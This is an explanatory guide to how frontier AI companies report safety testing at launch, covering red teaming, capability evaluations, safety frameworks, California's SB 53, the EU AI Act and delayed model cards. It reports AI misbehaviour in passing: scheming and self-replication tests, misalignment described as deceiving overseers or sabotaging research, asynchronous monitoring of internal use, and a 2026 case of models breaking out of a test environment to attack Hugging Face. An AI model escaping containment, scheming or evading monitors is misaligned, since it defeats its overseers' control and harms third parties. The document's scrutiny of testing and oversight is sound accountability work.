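# Safety-Testing Claims at Frontier AI Model Launches and How to Check Them

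## What companies say about safety testing at a launch

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, though companies and laws define the term differently. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all build them. A model launches on the day people outside the company can first use it, even if the release is labelled "preview" or "experimental". The company usually publishes an account of its safety testing that day, which may be one paragraph in a blog post or a document of more than a hundred pages. The company ran most of the tests itself, and judging its account takes some knowledge of how models are made and what the tests can detect.

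### From training to launch

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns from a very large body of text, and for many newer models from images and audio as well. The resulting model can continue almost any passage of text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Post-training shapes that behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, describes this stage. OpenAI first trains the model on exemplary answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI rates the answers by a set of reward signals (is the answer correct, is it safe, do users like it), and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model's final behaviour depends on which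 signals the company chose and how heavily it weighted each.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model as it stands at one point. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently. For example, OpenAI wanted GPT‑4o, which it launched in May 2024 and which handles speech as well as text, to refuse to identify people by their voices. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), an early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the deployed version in 98%. The developer also builds safeguards around the model, such as a separate program that checks outputs and blocks some of them. The model can also change after launch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each with new post-training.

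### The kinds of test

Much of the testing is automated. The developer sends a fixed set of prompts to the model, and a program, often another model, scores the answers. For example, OpenAI converted its existing text prompts for disallowed content into speech and scored transcripts of GPT‑4o's spoken replies. The model avoided unsafe answers in 99% of the text cases and 100% (rounded) of the audio cases. The main advantage of this method is that developers can easily reuse the prompts on the next version, but it only catches failures that someone has written prompts for.

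It also matters whether a bad score can stop the launch. In a May 2025 post, OpenAI described its safety evaluations as "blocking", but these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. It used its tests for hallucination (confidently inventing facts) and deception more to track progress than to hold back a release, though it promised in the same post to treat such problems as grounds for blocking in future. So a company can truthfully report that it tested for deception even if no score on that test would have delayed the launch.

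In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises this work with outside testers. OpenAI chooses testers for their expertise, decides which version of the model they get, gives them an interface and instructions, and has them document what they find. Testing of GPT‑4o revealed a new kind of failure, in which the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built a safeguard against it and an automated evaluation to measure how well the safeguard worked. Red teaming can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common the failure is. If testers find nothing, they may have run out of time or ideas.

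A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For GPT‑4o, OpenAI randomly assigned biology experts and novices to answer questions relevant to creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT‑4o, or a research-only GPT‑4o specially trained to answer such questions without refusing. The research-only version was needed because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. The effort to draw out the most a model can do, through special training, better prompts or added tools, is called elicitation. In the cyber tests, OpenAI gave GPT‑4o standard hacking tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt on 172 tasks from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each task, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college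 level and 1% at professional level. Low scores like these are reassuring only to the extent that the tester tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, since a weak set-up also produces them.

Outside organisations run some of the tests. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran a simple agent based on GPT‑4o on 77 multi-step computer tasks and compared it with humans working under various time limits. Apollo Research tested GPT‑4o for the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

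OpenAI also runs less formal checks. Some of its staff spend time talking with a new model. Once a candidate has passed the safety checks, the company gives it to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage patterns with those for the existing version, which mostly measures whether people like the model.

### Who decides

OpenAI sets its rules for the gravest risks in its safety framework, the published policy in which a company defines risk thresholds and the safeguards it requires at each. When GPT‑4o launched, the version in force was the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under it, a Preparedness team ran the evaluations and rated the model Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN). An internal Safety Advisory Group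 reviewed the case and made a recommendation. The chief executive or their designee then decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

The advisory group had no veto. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and, under the framework, could decide without it. In effect, the executive responsible for the company's commercial results decided whether to launch, with the board as the check. OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations at intervals the advisory group would set. In 2023 OpenAI also described a joint board with Microsoft that approved either company's deployment of models above a certain capability threshold.

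A revision in April 2025 reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical, and left the final decision with management, the technology news site The Decoder reported. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite. By then it had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It is also now less clear who does the testing inside the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denies it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

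### The documents

At a launch, a developer may publish several documents that look alike but serve different purposes. The launch post announces the model and covers what it can do, what it costs and who can use it, with a few paragraphs on safety. In the system card, the developer reports how it tested the model for safety and what it found. Google, Meta and xAI mostly call this document a model card. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑4o contains a summary of the training data, a description of the red teaming, a list of risks with the safeguard and test results for each, the ratings under the Preparedness Framework, the work of METR and Apollo, and a discussion of wider effects on society. A technical report mainly covers how the developer built the model and how it performs on benchmarks, sometimes with a chapter on safety.

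A company writes its safety framework before a given model exists, so the framework contains rules but no test results. When a company announces that it tested a model under its framework, a reader can find the thresholds in the framework but needs the system card to learn what happened in the tests.

Companies put the same safety material in different kinds of document. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight such documents. Google spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro over a short model card, a separate report on its safety framework and a supplement on methods, whereas Meta put its case for Muse Spark into one long report. Model cards were originally short academic documents that accompanied a trained model, so a reader may stop at Google's brief card and miss most of the argument. Other cards are much longer, such as Anthropic's 124-page card for Claude 4,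 but a long document is not necessarily a good one. Samadi judges the better documents to be those that let an outsider reconstruct how the company went from a measured capability, through a threshold and a safeguard, to the decision to release. This is one scholar's reading of a small set of documents, but the criterion is sensible.

### Why readers have to rely on the company

Outsiders can repeat some of the tests, because several benchmarks are public and anyone with an account can try to get a model to misbehave. The tests that bear on severe harm are harder to repeat. A university group repeating OpenAI's biology experiment would need the research-only version of GPT‑4o that answers without refusing, which OpenAI does not offer to the public. It would also need the questions and scoring rubrics that OpenAI designed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological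 agents. Repeating the early red teaming would require checkpoints that OpenAI never released.

Companies have reasonable grounds for some of this secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues point out that red teaming produces hazardous information, since a published trick for extracting harmful material would help people who want that material. A detail missing from a system card therefore doesn't prove that the company had something to hide.

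The company designs the tests, runs most of them, sets the pass mark and announces the result, and it earns money if the model is cleared to launch. Ahmad and colleagues, who are OpenAI's own researchers, list reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest" among the benefits of bringing in outside experts, and they conclude that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds". Outside experts help only in part, because the company selects them and decides what they may see. They can also have their own interests, since early access to a model may give them an advantage in research or business. When OpenAI published its pass marks in 2023, it called its own estimates of the levels from Medium to Critical "speculative".

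### Six questions to put to a claim

A statement such as "we tested the model extensively with outside experts" combines several claims, and a reader can check it only after separating them.

1. **Which model?** The testers may have had an early checkpoint, a version without safeguards, a near-final candidate or the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues note that the choice of version influences what red teamers find, and that early snapshots may give unrepresentative answers.
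2. **Tested when?** A finding holds for the model as it was on the day. With five major updates in a year, a result from before launch may no longer describe what users have.
3. **For how long?** Elicitation and red teaming both take time, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that more robust models will take more effort to break. The same number of days may thus reveal less about a newer model than it did about an older one.
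4. **By whom?** "External" can mean individuals whom the company recruited and instructed, or an organisation such as METR that publishes its own report.
5. **With what result?** A label is less than a number. OpenAI rated GPT‑4o Low for autonomy. Behind the rating was a score of 0% over 100 trials on tasks that required the model to copy itself and keep running from start to finish, although it managed some of the intermediate steps.
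6. **Supporting what conclusion?** Between the number and the verdict stands a rule, and the reader needs the rule too. OpenAI compared the persuasive effect of GPT‑4o's text with that of articles by professional writers. GPT‑4o was not more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that the model "marginally" crossed from Low into Medium. It reached this verdict by thresholds that it had registered in advance, but the system card does not give their values, so an outsider can see the data and the verdict without being able to get from one to the other.

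### The safety paragraphs of the GPT‑4o launch post

OpenAI launched GPT‑4o on 13 May 2024 with a post on its website, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). Nearly all the post's claims about safety testing are in two short paragraphs, which are fairly typical of launch posts.

OpenAI begins by stating that it "evaluated GPT‑4o according to our Preparedness Framework" and in line with its voluntary commitments. There was no fixed list of tests for the company to work through, though a reader would probably infer one from this wording. In the framework, OpenAI left the details of the evaluations to a later scorecard, and the sample scorecard has placeholders where the percentages should be. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had met the framework's other obligations, such as independent audits, by launch day, and the statement is compatible with either answer.

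The launch post then states that GPT‑4o "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". Medium has a specific meaning in the framework, though most readers will take it as the tolerable middle of a scale. A model is at Medium for CBRN if it meaningfully improves existing experts' ability to create a known threat, and at Medium for cybersecurity if it makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by halving the time they need. The post's sentence would be true even of a model that reached Medium in all four categories, but GPT‑4o scored Low in three and Medium only in persuasion.

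OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards. If the claim refers to scores after safeguards, it is therefore true of every model that OpenAI launches in keeping with its own rules. It shows that OpenAI considered the rule met, but it doesn't show by what margin. The post now also contains a scorecard with the separate ratings, marked "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the launch. That date applies to the ratings and does not establish that readers could see them on launch day. The importance OpenAI gives a category can also change after a model is rated. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT‑4o had reached Medium, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

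OpenAI also says the assessment involved automated and human evaluations "throughout the model training process". A few tests at a few checkpoints spread over the training period would fit this wording, though it suggests a long and steady examination that ended with the finished model. The post doesn't include a start date or the number of days spent testing. OpenAI later added in the system card that there had been "a final sweep before model launch", which took about a week according to press accounts.

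OpenAI also states that it tested versions from before and after the safety mitigations, using custom fine-tuning and prompts to draw out the model's capabilities. This is the most informative sentence in the two paragraphs because it partly tells readers which versions were tested and shows that the company made some effort at elicitation. OpenAI does not say that the later version is the one it released to the public, though readers will naturally assume so. They may well be right, but a version with safeguards in place can still go through more training before release.

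The second paragraph describes "extensive external red teaming" with "70+ external experts" in fields such as social psychology, bias and fairness, and misinformation. OpenAI says the purpose was to find risks that the "newly added modalities" introduced or amplified. It does not say that the experts found the product acceptable, though someone reading quickly will probably think so. The main new feature of GPT‑4o was speech, but on launch day OpenAI released only text and image inputs and text outputs, and held the voice features back for further work. A good part of the red teaming therefore concerned features that were not yet available. The fields OpenAI names are also not closely related to weapons and cyberattacks, so the experts' involvement lends little support to the ratings in the previous paragraph.

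The post omits the hours the experts spent, the checkpoints they had and what they found. The system card gives some of these details. OpenAI counts more than 100 external red teamers there, who worked in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people from early March to late June 2024 (the phases add up to 170, so presumably many people took part more than once). The campaign therefore continued for about six weeks after the launch, and the post mentions "extended red team access starting today". This was the right order for the voice features, which OpenAI was testing before release. But users already had the text model when METR and Apollo Research, the two outside organisations in the card, began their work. The "external" experts in the launch post were individuals working within OpenAI's own programme.

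OpenAI states in the post that it used the red teamers' findings, which it calls "these learnings", "to build out our safety interventions". This means that the findings led to some changes, but a reader would infer that the problems were solved. The system card supports the claim and partly contradicts the inference. The safeguard against voice imitation caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. For a few other weaknesses, including a loss of safety robustness when the audio was noisy or someone interrupted the model, OpenAI described the remedies as "nascent or still in development". A reader in May could not have known which problems belonged to which group. For further details, OpenAI referred the public to a "forthcoming system card", which it published on 8 August 2024.

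## What companies have promised and what the law requires

When OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated GPT‑4o in line with its voluntary commitments, it was referring to promises that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. No American law then required developers to publish their safety tests of frontier models. California has required this since January 2026, New York and Illinois have followed, and the European Union has its own rules. To judge whether a launch fell short, a reader has to know which of these promises and laws applied on the launch date and exactly what they required, which is often less than people assume.

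### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House, among other things, to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. Each report was to cover the safety evaluations the company had run, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them. It was also to cover the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing the company had used to judge the model fit to deploy.

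The promise covers only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a company can argue that a smaller or cheaper model falls outside it. The text gives GPT‑4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The promise also sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its report two months after launch has arguably kept it. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, and they agreed to no penalty for breaking them. xAI, founded that year, was not among the seven companies.

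xAI did join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

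The Seoul text is weaker than the White House text on publishing test results. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. A company could probably meet these terms by publishing a framework and a general account of its practice, without any test scores for the model it had just launched. British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the text gives nobody the power to decide such a complaint.

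A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes several cases. xAI's first framework, a February 2025 draft, was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the company's own deadline. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original Anthropic policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but his account is a reason to read test results carefully when a different result would have forced the company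 to stop.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant to checking a launch apply to large frontier developers.

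The statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. This goes well beyond the Seoul promise, because a company that violates its own framework now breaks the law. The framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of third parties and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The statute sets no threshold that every company must adopt and requires no test that every company must run.

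The second public document is the transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card or model card that contains all this meets the requirement.

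The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. OpenAI published the system card for GPT‑4o almost three months after launch, and a delay like that would now break the law for any model above the computing threshold. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition has no exemption for a "preview" or "experimental" release. It does exclude access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This exclusion covers outside testers, but it might also tempt a company to describe a wide early release as an evaluation.

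The same deadline applies to "a substantially modified version" of an existing model. The statute doesn't define that phrase, but it requires the developer to explain in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. This matters for a product that changes as often as GPT‑4o did, because a critic who argues that an update required a new report has to start from the company's own criterion. If that criterion is vague, there may be little to enforce.

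The required summaries also cover only part of a testing claim. They give the results in some form and show whether outsiders were involved. The statute does not require the developer to identify the checkpoint it tested, the dates of the tests or how many days they took. Developers may also redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of material they removed and why.

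SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. A large developer's claim that "we tested this model under our framework" could therefore violate California law if it is materially misleading, even if it is literally true. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

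However, the ban is narrow because it concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim about testing for bias or flattery would normally fall outside this part of the law, though general consumer-protection law might apply.

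A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation, so a long-running breach might lead to more than $1 million in penalties. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has duties under this chapter but faces no matching fine.

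Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and made assessments of models in internal use confidential. Amendments also removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Without an auditor, the attorney general depends heavily on insiders. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year.

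### The complaint about GPT‑5.3‑Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations. These evaluations use hacking competitions, known flaws in web applications and simulated networks.

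OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model rated High until it has sufficiently minimised the model's risks. It also requires safeguards against misalignment when a model has High cyber capability and OpenAI uses it on a large scale inside the company. Misalignment means that a model works against what its developer intended, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards and had therefore broken both its framework and California law.

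OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, writing, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous." It conceded that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant that the safeguards become necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

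*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the rule before the dispute, when nobody yet had a stake in this model. Its summary is much like the Midas Project's later one: High cyber capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. But it ends with the word "probably", so although the Midas Project's interpretation was the natural one, at least one careful reader had found the text less than certain. Other critics saw no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said as much on X, and Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

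OpenAI's interpretation also requires it to know whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for this and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests performance on command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on those tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since OpenAI's previous model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

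Another passage in the card gives that reply some support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw GPT‑5.3‑Codex keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The centre's own specialists took part in the testing, so this doesn't establish that the model could work alone for that long, but it gives some reason to doubt a negative verdict based on substitute tests.

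As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months and had seen signs of a low tendency toward misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not stop actions as they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not meet its framework's standard for a report on safeguards against internal risks. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends largely on whether the rule applied. If it did, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI complied, given its own description of the monitoring.

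SB 53's good-faith exception probably gives OpenAI only limited protection here, because it covers false or misleading statements but not the duty to comply with the framework. In defense of its statements, OpenAI could point out that it disclosed its interpretation on launch day. If it honestly misread its own rule, the attorney general might seek a smaller penalty, but under the law's plain wording OpenAI would still be in breach. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

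The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, but the investigation he discussed concerned sexualised images generated by xAI's chatbot (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

The Midas Project renewed its complaint in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argued that a model able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). The incident strengthens the case about the newer models, GPT‑5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, but it is not evidence of what GPT‑5.3‑Codex could do in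 February. OpenAI chose the contents of its Preparedness Framework, which Nolan's article calls a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement, but SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law.

By early September Bonta had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He can also use a binding agreement he signed with OpenAI when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. It requires, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI has meanwhile proposed a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for attempts to get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's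 confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Under SB 53 as enacted, most kinds of reportable "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so a break-in that hurts nobody could go unreported.

### Which framework counts

The complaint assumes that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. That assumption needs checking for any company with more than one framework. OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the replies Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that the law applied to a different document, but a company's lawyers could make that argument later.

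Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Gallagher writes, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The compliance framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher works for a critic of these companies, but her point follows from the statute's design, because a company that writes detailed rules into the binding document gives the attorney general more grounds to sue. A reader who finds a firm promise in a company's safety policy should check whether it also appears in the document the company filed under the law.

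Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework does not commit OpenAI to any particular safeguard. If they are right, OpenAI could rarely be found in breach of a duty to comply with it, and the Midas Project may have found one of the few sentences definite enough for a dispute about compliance.

Supporters of SB 53 see the freedom it gives companies as sensible for now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and the state checks their claims, so that lawmakers can gather evidence before setting detailed rules. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI, has similarly argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best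 standards. The argument is reasonable for standards but less convincing for checking, because California removed the audits and the report calls for the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The report also lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies more on a regulator than on the public. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies definitions and scope as points on which governments still disagree. Because the EU and California set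 different thresholds, the same launch can fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act does not require the provider to publish its safety results. A code of practice from July 2025 details how to meet these duties, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies by other means.

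Under that chapter, a signatory writes a model report for each model with systemic risk. It describes the model, the evaluations and their results, any reports from independent evaluators, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report contains roughly what a sceptical reader of a launch post would want to see, but it goes to the AI Office. It is due by the time the company places the model on the market, or up to fifteen working days later if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company may leave out sensitive commercial information.

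Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, many times the penalty California can seek for one violation. A developer may therefore have given European officials a detailed account of tests that its public system card barely mentions.

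### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a comparable law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

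Illinois goes further in one respect by requiring independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. An auditor could look at records that outside readers don't see, such as which checkpoint a team tested and when. But Gallagher warns that an audit achieves little if the standard is weak, and thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework.

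Congress could still override all three laws. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the combination of federal inaction and pressure on the states "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose a federal duty to publish a safety framework.

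### What the public gets to see

An outsider can check only the duties in the middle column below. If an entry is missing there, the company may still have given the material to an official who must keep it confidential.

| Rules | Published to everyone | Disclosed to a government body |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Report with test results for each significant new model | No model report required |
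| Seoul commitments (2024) | Safety framework and a general account of how the company applies it | Further detail, where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 (2026) | Safety framework; transparency report by the day of deployment | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of the model report, only where necessary | Full framework and model report; serious incidents |
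| RAISE Act (2027) and SB 315 | Safety framework | Safety incidents |

For a launch in 2024 or the first half of 2025, critics can hold a company only to its own promises, its framework if it had one, and general law. A late or missing safety report from that period may break a commitment, but it cannot violate SB 53, which was not yet in force.

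## Safety reports published late or not at all

Between May 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI all launched important models without publishing a safety report the same day. Most of the reports came out weeks or months later, and one never did. When asked why, the companies and their advisers said that the model was experimental, that it wasn't a frontier model, that staff had tested it but had not yet published anything, or that a fuller report would follow. Some of these explanations are better than others, but judging any of them requires knowing how late the report was, which can be hard to establish.

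### How to measure a delay

A report's delay is counted from the first day that outsiders other than the company's testers could use the model. This includes access through a preview or an API, which lets programmers build the model into their own software. If the company widens access in steps, each step should have its own date, because a model poses less risk when only a few vetted customers can use it than when it is in a popular app.

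The delay runs until the first day the public could read a safety report. A company's own dates can be misleading. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a single date for each card, when Google "published or updated" it. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, although Google had published a first card in April. A reader who relied on the list would calculate a delay of three months instead of about three weeks. The date on a document's cover can also differ from the day it went online. News reports from the time and archived web pages are better evidence. If they only narrow the publication date to a range, the delay is also a range.

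The last step is to compare versions of the report. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, and the version it published later that month had 17. xAI's first card for Grok 4 listed the UK AI Security Institute as a tester of the model's hacking abilities. A day or two later, xAI had removed the name but left the card's date as 20 August 2025. Saving a copy on the first day helps readers hold a company to what it originally reported.

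A delay in publication is not direct evidence of when the testing happened. A company can finish its tests before launch and publish the results late, or publish on launch day while some tests are still running.

### GPT‑4o and deep research

OpenAI promised a "forthcoming" system card in its GPT‑4o launch post on 13 May 2024 and published it 87 days later, on 8 August.

Red teaming of the unreleased voice features continued until late June, which reasonably explains part of the wait. In the last phase, testers used the iPhone app's voice mode to hold live conversations with what OpenAI calls "final model candidates". A card published in May could not have included the results.

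But users had the text model from the first day, and most of the ratings for severe risks concerned text. OpenAI had finished its last round of severe-risk tests before the launch. It could have published the text results in May and added the voice results in the summer, so 87 days is a fair measure of the delay for the text model. The delay for voice, if any, was much shorter. OpenAI mentions a "limited alpha" of the voice mode in the card, so a small group of users may have had it before the card came out. External red teaming of the API was still going on in August.

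In early 2025, OpenAI was late again with a system card, this time for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports on what it finds. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that the card came weeks after the release. The unfinished voice mode therefore can't fully explain OpenAI's delays.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" defence

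Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had carried out "pre-release testing" and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google still had not released the report a week later, when Fortune published Nolan and Kahn's article.

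The card appeared about three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology. He called the six pages "meager documentation" and saw in them a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. The card omitted important results, such as those of red teaming for help with biological weapons. Bankston thought this suggested that Google had launched the model before it finished testing, and still hadn't finished. He also considered a more innocent possibility, that Google had the results but now waited to publish them until a model was available to all its users. The late card fits both explanations. Google's statement of 2 April is only weak evidence against the first, because the spokesperson named no test and gave no result.

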